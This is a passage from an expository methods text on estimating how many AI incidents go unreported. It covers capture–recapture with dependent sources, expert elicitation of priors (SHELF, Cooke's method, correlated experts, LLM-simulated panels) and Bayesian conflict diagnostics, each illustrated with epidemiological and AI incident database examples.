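A scandal can distort the result even if neither list copies the other. For example, 1,000 incidents might occur in quiet months and another 1,000 in the months after a scandal. Two lists each record 10 percent of incidents in the quiet months and 50 percent afterwards, independently within each period. Each list then has 600 incidents, and they share 260, so the formula gives about 1,385 instead of 2,000. Applied to each period separately, it gives 1,000 both times. An analyst who knows when attention changed can therefore remove this error by splitting the data at that point. Splitting by severity helps in the same way if severe incidents are more likely to appear on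 both lists.

But splitting the records leaves fewer shared entries in each group, and if a group has none, the formula divides by zero. Chan, Silverman and Vincent (2019), in *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data*, found that data on human trafficking victims often include pairs of lists with nobody in common. Standard software then tries to estimate a parameter whose best value is minus infinity, stops at some large negative number and reports a meaningless standard error. AI data would soon have the same problem. The AI Incident Database, for example, has only two entries for 2024 about chatbots and self-harm, far too few to divide by month.

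Relying on the same news coverage causes a deeper problem. Suppose 12,000 incidents happen and the press covers 1,200 of them. List A records a quarter of the covered incidents and list B independently records a third. They have 300 and 400 entries and share 100, as in the first example, so the formula again gives 1,200. That is the correct number of incidents in the press, but it leaves out the other 10,800. An analyst cannot estimate how many incidents never reach the news by comparing news-based lists, however many there are.

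The formula's result also depends heavily on the missing overlap figures. It would be about 11,700 incidents in total if 2,000 of the 2,872 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC were also in the OECD monitor, but about 38,100 if only 500 were. Even with the real figure, the result would at best estimate how many incidents the press had covered.

A few researchers have begun to use capture–recapture on AI systems, though for other purposes. For example, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses it to estimate how many actions by AI agents are missing from logs, but only with synthetic data.

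### Four perfect fits for drug users in England

With three lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence from the data. They can count seven groups: one of people on all three lists, three of people on exactly two, and three of people on only one. The size of the eighth group, people on no list, is unknown. Statisticians usually fit a log-linear model, which has a term for the overall level, one for each list, one for each pair and one for all three together. That makes eight terms for seven counts, so the analyst has to fix at least one term by assumption. Adding more lists does not solve this, because the full model always has one more term than there are counts.

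*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) showed the consequences with data on people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–2010. Records of drug treatment, arrests for possession and probation contained 192,551 different people. Four models with seven terms each perfectly fitted the seven counts, one for each combination of records in which a person could appear.

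| Assumption | People on no list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 95,400 | 288,000 |
| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 180,600 | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 211,500 | 404,000 |
| All pairs may be dependent, but the strength of each pair's dependence is the same whether or not people are on the third list | 734,500 | 927,000 |

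Tests of fit cannot distinguish between these models, and their 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap. Analysts usually drop the term for all three lists together, an assumption that the statistician Cormack called an "act of faith". Dropping it gives the total of 927,000, or 2.7 percent of adults aged 15 to 64. This is more than three times the previously published estimate, and experts considered it infeasible. When Jones and colleagues added prison records as a fourth list, the best-fitting model gave an even less plausible total of 1,614,000.

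Jones and colleagues were particularly concerned about referrals. Police and courts send drug users to treatment, and an arrest can lead to probation. Someone who reaches the treatment list through a referral is on two lists but was found only once. AI databases have the same problem when editors copy entries.

The models were tested on two simulated populations of 200,000 people each. In the first, two otherwise independent lists referred people to a third. The true number of people on no list was 86,595, but the usual convention gave an estimate of 60,400, with an interval that excluded the true number. One of the other models that fit the data perfectly gave 85,500, but an analyst would have no basis in the data for preferring it.

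In the second population, two pairs of lists were already dependent, and one list also referred people to another. No log-linear model with seven terms or fewer can represent this. The true number of people on no list was 57,114, but the four models that fit the data perfectly gave estimates of 9,700, 38,300, 163,700 and 734,500. Jones and colleagues then built a Bayesian model of the referral process itself and estimated 56,900, with a credible interval of 55,000 to 58,800. This worked because they knew which lists referred people to which others. For the real data, they concluded that the dependence was too complex to estimate without more information.

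Three AI databases would also provide seven counts and leave the eighth, the number of incidents missing from all three, unknown. A model could therefore fit their overlaps perfectly and still give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of several.

### One database divided by reporter

The closest published analogue to an AI incident database may be the Missing Migrants Project, in which the International Organization for Migration collects reports of deaths on migration routes. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) estimated how many deadly incidents the project had missed on that route between 2014 and 2025. They had only one database, so they used its source notes to make separate lists of the incidents reported by international organisations, government bodies, charities and the media. An incident could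 appear on more than one list. Of the 1,562 incidents, international organisations had reported 72 percent and the media 30 percent.

Zens and Sigman expected these lists to be dependent, partly because journalists use government press releases. Their model sorts the incidents into hidden classes, each with its own reporting probabilities and typical number of deaths. One class might consist of small boats that sink far from the coast. The model treats the lists as independent within a class, but they will still be dependent overall if they all cover the same classes well and the other classes poorly. The model also lets the mix of classes change between the summer and winter of each year.

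The estimated total was between 2,170 and 2,952 deadly incidents (95 percent credible interval), so the database contained 53 to 72 percent of them. If journalists repeat other sources even within a class, the true total is probably higher.

The source notes could also be incomplete. Staff who learn of an incident from a UN office may not record that a newspaper covered it too. Zens and Sigman expect such gaps to make their estimate too low, but the two-list formula suggests the opposite. If half of the 100 incidents shared by the earlier lists of 300 and 400 lose one of their two source labels, with each list losing 25 incidents, the estimate rises from 1,200 to about 2,060. This happens because the overlap halves while each list shrinks by less than a tenth.

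A researcher could divide the AI Incident Database in the same way, since it links each incident to its articles. The resulting lists would probably be much more dependent than those for migrants. Most of the database comes from journalists, who follow one another's stories, whereas coast guards, UN staff and rescue crews can each learn of a shipwreck directly.

### Ways to correct for dependence

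The simplest remedy is to merge dependent sources into one list and remove the duplicates, which requires reliable matching. Merging prevents double counting, but the analyst can no longer use the overlap between those sources to estimate how many incidents all of them missed. For that estimate, the analyst needs another list that does not depend on the news, such as California's collision register.

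Another remedy is to record where each entry came from. Jones and colleagues recommend noting who referred a person and when the person appeared on each list. An AI database could ask contributors how they found a case. Dates also help, because an entry that appeared on list B first cannot have been copied from list A.

In the example with 60 copied incidents, such notes would replace the guess that B's editors would have missed all 60 if they hadn't copied them. Of the 240 incidents on list A that nobody copied, B's editors found 40 independently, or one in six. They also found 300 incidents that are not on A. If they found one in six of those outside A too, there were 1,800 such incidents, and adding the 300 on A gives a total of 2,100. This assumes that B's editors would have found the copied incidents at the same rate as the others. If editors mostly copy prominent cases, which they would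 probably have found anyway, the total is between 1,200 and 2,100.

A more ambitious remedy is a joint likelihood, a formula for the probability of all the datasets together that accounts for how one record can lead to another. *Inferring Epidemics from Multiple Dependent Data via Pseudo-Marginal Methods* (Corbella, Presanis and colleagues, 2022) develops one for flu. Its data include counts of hospital patients with flu and of admissions to intensive care. A patient who moves from a ward to intensive care can be in both datasets, so multiplying their probabilities would use some of the same information twice.

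Corbella and colleagues compared the joint likelihood with a model that assumed independence, using 1,000 simulated epidemics. Few patients were likely to be in both datasets in half of the epidemics, but many were in the other half, because 90 percent of hospital patients went on to intensive care and the system detected 90 percent of those. They first estimated only how the virus spread. With little overlap, the two models gave almost the same results. With large overlap, the model that assumed independence gave a smaller variance for every spread parameter in all 500 epidemics, so its estimates were consistently overconfident.

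The difference was less clear when the models also estimated how severe the disease was. Both models then estimated most parameters with similar precision. The exception was the probability that a hospital patient would need intensive care, which links the two datasets. When the overlap was large, the joint model estimated this probability more precisely in all 500 epidemics. Assuming independence can therefore also waste information, because the overlap helps to estimate how often one event leads to the next.

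The joint likelihood has no simple formula, so the analyst has to approximate it. The first comparison did this by simulating the hidden hospital and intensive care cases 2,000 times for each set of parameter values tried. The analyst also has to know how a case can get from one dataset to the other and how long that takes.

A joint model for AI incident databases could include the probability that the press covers an incident and, for each database, the probability that it records an incident the press has covered. This would give a more realistic interval for the number of incidents the press covered. The model still could not estimate how many incidents happened, because the share that the press covers would remain unknown.

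For scandals, an analyst could add a shared reporting effect to a hierarchical model:

log reporting probability = source's average + shared monthly effect + source's own monthly effect

With the shared effect, the model allows reporting to rise in every database at once, so it does not count three simultaneous increases as three independent signs of more harm. But the databases alone are not enough to distinguish a rise in attention from a rise in incidents.

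The analyst therefore needs either a measure of attention, such as the Google searches that Abraham and colleagues used, or a source that attention does not affect. Swab tests were such a source in the flu pandemic. They showed what share of patients with flu-like symptoms had the pandemic strain, so statisticians could separate visits caused by that strain from other visits. For chatbots, regular reviews of a random sample of conversations could provide similar information.

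### What the HIV method requires

The HIV model multiplies the probabilities of the datasets together, so the datasets must be independent given the model's unknowns. They can still be strongly correlated overall. For example, clinics and surveys both find more infections when HIV becomes more common, but this causes no problem because prevalence is one of the unknowns.

The model can also treat the effect of a scandal as an unknown. If it includes the shared monthly effect, two databases may be independent given that effect, and the analyst can still multiply their probabilities. But if one database copies from the other, an entry on list A makes the same entry on list B more likely, even when the analyst knows the incident rate, the exposure and both reporting probabilities exactly. The analyst then has to replace the product of the probabilities with a joint likelihood. De Angelis and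 Presanis helped to develop the one for flu, which fits into the same Bayesian framework.

The HIV method can therefore use sources that depend on one another, as long as the model describes that dependence correctly. To do this for AI incidents, an analyst would need matched records, notes on where entries came from and at least one source outside the news. Without them, the analyst has to treat the strength of the dependence as another unknown and give it a prior.

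## Turning expert judgement into priors

Many of the quantities in the preceding sections, above all the reporting probability, need a prior because nobody has measured them. Statisticians often obtain priors through expert elicitation, a formal procedure for asking experts what they believe and how sure they are. Few experts think in probability distributions, so the analyst asks simpler questions and fits a distribution to the answers.

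### From a belief to a curve

In its second year, the invented chatbot had 25 million conversations and 20 reports. An analyst could ask an expert, "Out of 1,000 incidents in which this chatbot harmed a user that year, how many had an entry in the database twelve months later?" The question has to specify the product, the harm, the database and the period. Otherwise two experts may interpret it differently, and the analyst can't sensibly combine their answers.

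Suppose the expert's middle estimate is 20, or 2 percent, and that they see a one in four chance that the number is below 10 and a one in four chance that it is above 40. These answers are the median and the quartiles. The analyst looks for a curve that matches them, and at least two standard curves do.

| Curve | Its quartiles and median | 95% range for the reporting probability | Incidents implied by 20 reports |
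|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0% | 0.27 to 15% | 130 to 7,500 |
| Beta(1.2, 41) | 1.0, 2.1 and 4.0% | 0.12 to 9.5% | 210 to 16,000 |

The expert might accept either curve, but the second doubles the upper limit for the number of incidents. The analyst should therefore explain to the expert what a curve implies beyond the quartiles. For example, the beta curve gives a 1 in 40 chance that fewer than one incident in 800 was reported, and an expert who finds this absurd can correct it.

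### Discussion until the group agrees

An analyst who consults several experts has to combine their beliefs. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes two common ways to do this and tests them on the same people.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies on discussion:

1. The experts learn the basics of probability and practise on a toy problem.
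2. They tell one another about their expertise, their evidence and any interest they have in the result.
3. Each expert privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles, and the analyst fits a curve.
4. The group sees all the curves and discusses why they differ.
5. The group agrees on one curve, checks what it implies and revises it if necessary.

If experts still disagree at the last step, the analyst asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. They can answer this without giving up their own opinions. The older Delphi method also lets experts revise their answers, but they usually stay anonymous and see only a summary of what the others wrote.

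### Weights from questions with known answers

Cooke's classical model instead uses a formula to combine the experts' judgements. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as treating experts as statistical hypotheses, which the analyst tests with seed questions. These come from the experts' field, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not.

For each question, an expert usually gives a median and a range that should contain the answer 90 percent of the time. With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have, on average, one answer below the range, nine between its lower end and the median, nine between the median and its upper end, and one above it. The calibration score is the p-value of a test that compares the actual counts with these expected counts. Counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 give a score of 0.62, while counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 give 0.006.

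The analyst multiplies this score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and drops experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. The analyst then scales the products to add up to one and uses them as weights to average the experts' curves. If the two experts above give equally narrow ranges, the first gets about a hundred times the weight of the second, although the first expert's ranges contained 16 answers and the second's contained 12.

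### How well the methods perform

Experts are often badly calibrated. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the classical model from 2006 to 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Weighted combinations of their judgements were more accurate and more informative than simple averages.

Cooke's method did even better in an earlier comparison of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts that it scored higher than equal weights in 44 studies, and higher than both equal weights and the best single expert in 27. But the comparison favoured his method because it used Cooke's own score and the same seed questions that had set the weights. A fairer test sets the weights with some of the questions and scores them on the rest. Resources' *Respectability Looming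 for Expert Judgment* reports such tests for 62 studies and concludes that weighting by performance is worthwhile.

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with Cooke's method while planning a clinical trial for motor neurone disease. Three specialists answered ten seed questions, first alone and then as a group. SHELF did best on two of three accuracy scores and Cooke's method on the third. With so few experts and questions, this is thin evidence. The specialists had also seen the anonymised individual answers before the group discussion, which gave SHELF the advantage of a second attempt. SHELF's probability distributions were also narrower, which could mean that the experts learned from the discussion or that it made them overconfident.

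The same study shows how much the weights can depend on a few seed questions. Four questions asked for a number per 100,000 people instead of a percentage, and one specialist's answers to these were far from the others'. Cooke's method gave that specialist no weight. Without the four questions, the same person would have had the largest weight, 45 percent.

Seed questions can also mislead if their answers are correlated. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) points out that one unexpected event can push many answers in the same direction, so a well-calibrated expert appears to have been wrong many times. In simulations, a test that should reject 5 percent of calibrated experts rejected up to 68 percent. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never make the set equivalent to more than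 about 15 independent ones.

Good questions for testing experts on AI incidents are hard to find. An analyst could ask how many collisions California's register will record next quarter, or how many deepfake cases the AI Incident Database will add. But one burst of press coverage would affect many of the database questions at once. And good answers about robotaxis don't prove that an expert can judge how many chatbot harms remain hidden, a number nobody knows.

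### Asking for something experts can reason about

In the HIV model, the experts compared untested men with tested men instead of estimating the total number of undiagnosed infections. Clinicians have experience relevant to this comparison, and clinic records provide the figure for tested men.

An AI expert asked to estimate the number of harmful conversations per million has no such starting point. The number depends on how people use the product, how often it fails and what counts as harm, and the expert mostly remembers cases from the news. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure and so overestimate how likely it is compared with common but less striking failures.

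*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that broad quantities are harder to estimate. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change one type of attack. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for the probability that a step in the attack would succeed. Part of this difference arises because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. Estimates of a small probability can still differ by a large factor, so asking for probabilities doesn't by itself prevent wide disagreement.

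To estimate the reporting probability, the analyst could ask experts about each of the six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone who runs a complaints desk may know how often users recognise that AI played a part, and an editor may know how many press articles the database misses. If the experts know each pass rate to within a factor of 1.5 and their errors are independent, the product of the six rates is uncertain by a factor of 2.7. If they overestimate every pass rate, the product can be too high by a factor of 11.

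Even a narrow question needs careful wording. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put Murray and colleagues' questions to panels of language models, including one about the ransom a victim pays. The briefing gave a 30 percent chance of payment and an average payment of $550,000, and four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from their product, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified that they meant the amount paid when a victim does pay, one model's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median. Human experts can misread a question in the same way, and nobody would notice without their written reasons.

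### Experts who have read the database

A prior should contain only information that is not already in the data. In the earlier hospital example, two of ten known incidents were in the database, which gave a credible interval of 6 to 52 percent for the reporting probability. Suppose an expert has read that study and states exactly this belief. If the analyst uses it as the prior and adds the ten cases again, the interval narrows to 8 to 42 percent. This extra precision is false because the analyst has counted the ten cases twice.

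Expert judgement about AI incidents is hard to keep independent of the incident databases, because the people who know most about the incidents also read and run the databases. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, is a contributing author of a large 2026 expert survey on AI risk, and many of the survey's authors also sat on its panel. Such a panel's estimate of an incident rate is partly based on the database, so an analyst who combines it with the database's counts as if the two were independent uses some of the same evidence twice.

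Experts may already have seen the incident database, in which case combining their priors with it counts the same evidence twice. Analysts can reduce this problem by asking experts how likely an incident is to be reported, since the database does not record unreported incidents. They can also ask experts which sources they used, as SHELF does, and leave those sources out of the data, or elicit the prior before a new dataset exists. None of these methods helps if all the experts formed their views from the same news stories, because their errors then go in the same direction.

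### How much another expert adds

The formula for averaging two correlated sources extends to a panel. If n experts estimate the logarithm of the reporting probability equally precisely, and any two of their errors have a correlation of r, then

variance of the average = variance of one expert × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

The second term shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, but r stays the same. A panel of n experts therefore gives as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent experts, which never exceeds 1 ÷ r.

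| Experts on the panel | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.3 | Worth if r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 272 | 272 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

High correlations between experts seem to be common, but they aren't universal. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research in which 93 percent of elicitation studies had correlations of 0.67 or higher. Among their own three specialists, the correlations between pairs were 0.68, −0.02 and −0.63.

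If nine experts each know the reporting probability to within a factor of 10 and their errors are independent, their average is accurate to within a factor of 2.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.67, the average is accurate only to within a factor of 6.9, and adding any number of similar experts would not bring that below 6.6. Adding one person with different evidence, such as a claims handler at an insurer, may therefore help more than adding dozens of researchers who follow the same news.

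Cooke's method and equal weighting average the experts' whole probability distributions, which avoids the mistake of automatically narrowing the result as the panel grows. But if all the distributions are centred on the same wrong value, their average will be too.

### Recent estimates from experts and language models

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study that asked 272 experts for probabilities of catastrophic harm. Between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

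The average for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4). The interval shows how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts. It would shrink with a larger panel even if all the experts shared the same error. Experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, which matter most for the average.

Nobody can check these probabilities until 2030. Saeri and colleagues report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but this means a platform's estimate could be as low as 1 percent where theirs is 10 percent. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people worried about AI may be more likely to answer. The probabilities are for catastrophes, so an analyst could not use them as priors for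 the rate of ordinary incidents.

Murray and colleagues asked experts for quantities closer to those in a statistical model. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the procedure, which is a modified Delphi. Each expert gives a best guess and a range in four steps designed to reduce overconfidence. The nine experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. They still differed widely in confidence, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates were not compared with real attacks.

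*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that experts who understand both AI and a particular kind of harm are scarce and expensive, so researchers have begun to replace them with language models. Lorenz and Fritz asked simulated expert panels to predict how well AI agents had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks, then could check the predictions against the known scores. The two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for a guess based on the other agents' mean score.

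Their stated uncertainty was less reliable. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. The models also needed good information, and most of their accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks. There is no table of similar results to give the models when asking them for the probability that a chatbot harm is reported.

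Dependence between experts is also unusually clear in simulated panels. Lorenz and Fritz gave each panel five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. On the ransomware questions, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by 0.5 after seeing a summary of one another's answers. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore close to one expert asked five times, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

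*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke-style weights to groups of language models answering test questions. The weights were most useful when some models were unreliable, while a simple average was competitive when all were strong. The models' answers, like the benchmark predictions, could be checked against known answers, but estimates of a hidden incident rate cannot.

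### An expert reading of self-driving incidents

Experts can also interpret database entries. After finding that statistical methods could not recover California's collision pattern from the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues used their knowledge of the industry to interpret its entries. They removed Teslas, because a human supervises them, and set aside the few cases outside California. They then assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven.

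The three turning points identified in the reading were Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. Abraham and colleagues say these include two of the most important shifts they had found through statistical analysis. They conclude that a person with such knowledge can make grounded statements about incident risk.

The test does not fully support that conclusion. Abraham and colleagues did the reading themselves instead of using a separate panel, and they analysed the benchmark register in the same paper. A fair test would give the entries to experts who had not seen the register and score their answers against it. As Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, the three dates also mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in the risk per mile. The reading could help an analyst decide where to split the data,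 but it does not produce a reporting probability, and a prior would still require a number and a range.

### When the range is too wide

Mengesha and colleagues turn to experts only if nobody has measured a quantity directly and no combination of indirect sources gives a usable estimate. The experts then give a plausible range for the quantity. If the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom, or if the experts can't agree, the analyst reports that the evidence does not support an estimate.

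One of the cases Mengesha and colleagues examine is wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. The public record contains a few such arrests a year and about 60,000 searches by federal agencies over roughly five years, so the available figures span four orders of magnitude. They say the case needs expert elicitation, but they did not carry it out and left the trend unclassified.

The rule prevents an analyst from presenting a guess as a measurement, but its result depends on which probability range counts as "plausible". The log-normal curve fitted earlier has a 95 percent range from 0.27 to 15 percent, a factor of 56, so the analyst may proceed. But its 99 percent range spans a factor of about 200, which would require the analyst to abstain. The analyst should therefore choose the probability level before asking the experts.

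The rule also favours overconfident experts, because their ranges are narrower. Suppose an expert gives a 90 percent range that extends a factor of 5 either way, a total span of 25, but only 60 percent of the answers to seed questions fell inside this expert's ranges. For a log-normal belief, correcting this overconfidence almost doubles the range's width on the logarithmic scale. The corrected range extends a factor of 23 either way and spans more than 500, so it fails the rule that the original range easily passed.

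Abstaining can also discard useful information. If experts are confident that between 100 and 20,000 people were harmed, the range is too wide for the rule, but it is enough for a regulator who must act above 50 cases.

### A prior that the data cannot correct

Additional reports barely change a prior for the reporting probability, so the estimate reflects the experts' belief about that probability almost unchanged. Whether an analyst should use such a prior at all is debatable.

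The main argument for using expert priors is that the alternatives also contain assumptions. Someone who reads a doubling of reports as a doubling of harm assumes, without saying so, that reporting probability and exposure are constant. A prior makes the assumption explicit, so a critic can replace it and recalculate. Experts also know things that no dataset contains, such as that few people tell a journalist about a conversation on self-harm. Ignoring this knowledge would mean treating a reporting probability of 90 percent as just as plausible as one of 1 percent.

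However, the result can look like a measurement when it is mostly opinion. A credible interval has the same form whether it comes from a thousand blood tests or the judgement of five people. Even the London HIV estimate depended heavily on the experts' priors, although the model had clinic records for tens of thousands of men. Most AI incident types have no comparable data. The experts' record is also poor, and there are no seed questions on hidden chatbot harms to show which experts to trust.

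Expert priors are harder to defend when the analyst wants to state how many incidents happened than when the analyst wants to know which conclusions hold under a wide range of beliefs. A narrow prior is particularly hard to defend for estimating the number of incidents, as the simulations for the Brazilian tuberculosis model showed. Testing conclusions under a range of beliefs requires a prior wide enough to allow for overconfidence, and a second calculation with the prior of an expert who disagrees. If the two calculations lead to different decisions, the analyst should report the disagreement instead of averaging the results, and look for a sample of known incidents to check against the database.

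## Checking whether the sources contradict one another

An evidence synthesis can produce a precise estimate even when its sources disagree, because combining them yields a compromise. Suppose source A gives an incident rate of 10 per million conversations (95 percent interval 6.7 to 15) and source B gives 40 (27 to 60). Combining them as equally good sources gives a rate of 20, with an interval of 15 to 27. This interval is proportionally narrower than either source's interval and lies in the gap between them. At least one source is probably wrong, or the two measure different things, but the combined estimate does not reveal either problem.

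### Comparing one source with the rest

Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, describe a general check called node-splitting. A directed acyclic graph is a diagram whose arrows show how the unknowns and the data in a model depend on one another. The analyst picks one unknown in the diagram and makes two copies of it. One source informs the first copy and all the other sources inform the second, so each copy has its own posterior. The analyst then compares them, usually on a logarithmic or log-odds scale:

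difference = first copy − second copy

conflict p-value = 2 × the smaller of Pr(difference > 0) and Pr(difference < 0)

A value near 0 means that the two posteriors hardly overlap. For sources A and B, it is about 2 in a million.

Presanis and colleagues tried the check on 12 sources about HIV in pregnant women. One source found that 10.6 percent of the women were born in sub-Saharan Africa. Three others measured HIV prevalence, which was 0.25 percent among all the women, 1.63 percent among those born in sub-Saharan Africa and 0.05 percent among the rest. These figures are linked:

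overall prevalence = African-born share × their prevalence + remaining share × prevalence among the rest

Solving for the African-born share gives 12.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 15 percent. In this simplified version of the check, the conflict p-value is about 0.2, so chance could easily explain the difference from 10.6 percent.

The full check found that two other sources conflicted with the rest. In one, 12 of 882 women had recently injected drugs, and in the other, 10 of 473 women who injected drugs had HIV. Together they imply that about 59 percent of infected women born outside sub-Saharan Africa injected drugs. Another study tested 31 infected women born outside sub-Saharan Africa for type B of the virus. In the model, all infected women who inject drugs have type B, as do about 12 percent of the others. About 20 of the 31 women should therefore have had type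 B, but only 5 did.

The check does not show where the error lies. The two sources on drug use could be unrepresentative, or the assumption about type B could be false.

### A conflict in the evidence for England and Wales

When Presanis and colleagues estimated HIV prevalence in England and Wales, they found that the census and a survey disagreed about how many women were born in sub-Saharan Africa (*Conflicting evidence in a Bayesian synthesis of surveillance data*, 2008). Slides by De Angelis (2011), *Epidemic monitoring using synthesis of information from multiple sources*, show that the model linked this number to HIV prevalence through the equation above, so an error in the number would also affect the prevalence estimates.

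Presanis and colleagues found the conflict by measuring how badly the model fitted each data item. This measure, the posterior mean deviance, is about 1 for an item that fits well and much higher for one that does not. The conflict arose because the model treated the survey as representative when it wasn't. They resolved it in two ways, by leaving out data and by adding a bias term.

### What the checks can miss

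A model can fit the data well even when its sources contradict one another. Presanis and colleagues' model of the 2009 flu pandemic included a prior for the share of infections that cause symptoms. The model could fit the conflicting data only by moving this share to an implausibly low value, so the conflict appeared in the posterior for that share rather than as a poor fit.

Conflict is also hard to detect when one of the estimates is very uncertain. The flu model estimated the number of people with symptoms twice, once from blood tests and once from doctors' visits and severe cases. The conflict p-values were below 0.1 for children, but most adult age groups had too few blood tests to reveal a conflict. AI data would often have this problem. If two independent estimates are each uncertain by a factor of 10, they have to differ by a factor of 26 before the p-value falls below 0.05.

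An analyst who doesn't know which sources might conflict can test every part of the model, but some of the tests will then give low p-values by chance. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2017) corrects for this and applies the method to a model of HIV among men who have sex with men in Poland. An overall test gave a p-value of 0.001, which suggests a conflict somewhere in the model. The lowest p-value for a single part was 0.008, but it rose to 0.175 after the correction, so the evidence for where the conflict lay was much weaker than the evidence that there was one.

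The priors caused part of the problem. Presanis and colleagues gave flat priors to the share of men in the group, their HIV prevalence and the proportion diagnosed. Multiplied together, these priors imply a median of about 1.1 million diagnosed men in Poland, far more than the records support. An AI analyst could make the same mistake with the six filters between a harm and a database entry. Flat priors on the six pass rates imply a median reporting probability of 0.34 percent, even though each prior looks neutral.

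The result can also depend on how the analyst splits the evidence. In a second example, on trials of stop-smoking programmes, the probability of no conflict was 95 percent under one split and 23 percent under another. The analyst may miss a contradiction between two sources if both are on the same side of the split.

One Polish source measured the prevalence of undiagnosed HIV. The other sources could not estimate that quantity without it, so they could not contradict it. Similarly, if only an expert prior informs the reporting probability for chatbot harms, there is no second estimate to compare with the prior.

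Node-splitting can locate a conflict without showing what kind of error caused it, as Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025) point out in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*. They add a parameter that represents one possible departure from the model, then calculate how fast the fit would change as that parameter moved away from its neutral value. A rapid change suggests that the departure is worth adding to the model. The method detected inconsistent data in simulations, but the analyst has to think of the possible error in advance.

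### Responding to a conflict

Once analysts find a conflict, they can add a bias term for a source, reduce its weight, block its influence on part of the model or leave it out. The table shows these responses applied to sources A and B.

| Response | Rate per million (95% interval) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Combine both unchanged | 20 (15 to 27) | Both measure the same rate without bias |
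| Add a bias term for B, within a factor of 10 | 10 (7 to 16) | A is unbiased |
| Add a bias term for A, within a factor of 10 | 38 (26 to 57) | B is unbiased |
| Give B a tenth of its weight | 11 (8 to 17) | B is less precise than it appears, but not consistently biased |
| Block B's influence on the rate | 10 (7 to 15) | B is unreliable for the rate, but useful elsewhere in the model |
| Leave B out | 10 (7 to 15) | B adds nothing reliable |

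The estimate is 10 or 38, depending on which source has the bias term. Deciding which choice is right requires knowledge from outside the two sources, such as evidence that A's classifier misses many harmful replies.

A bias term can absorb almost any disagreement between sources unless experts can limit its size and direction. In a flu example from De Angelis and Presanis, the official estimate of the number of people over 65 with symptoms was about 77,000, and the model's was about 2,000. Adding a bias term reduced the deviance from 175 to 0.92 but hardly changed the model's estimate. De Angelis and Presanis added the term because they thought the official figures were too low, but in this age group it had to correct an official figure about 40 times higher than the model's.

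Models with different bias terms can also fit the data about equally well but give different estimates. De Angelis shows this with the prevalence of hepatitis C, a virus that often spreads through injecting drugs. Household surveys seemed to miss many people who inject, and a model without a bias term estimated prevalence at 0.32 percent. Four models with bias terms fitted better. One assumed that the surveys missed current and former users to the same degree, and estimated 0.82 percent. Another gave the two groups separate biases, and estimated 0.60 percent. These two models scored 976 and 978 on a standard measure of fit and complexity, too close to choose between them. Most of the difference in their estimates came from former users, whose numbers no source measured directly.

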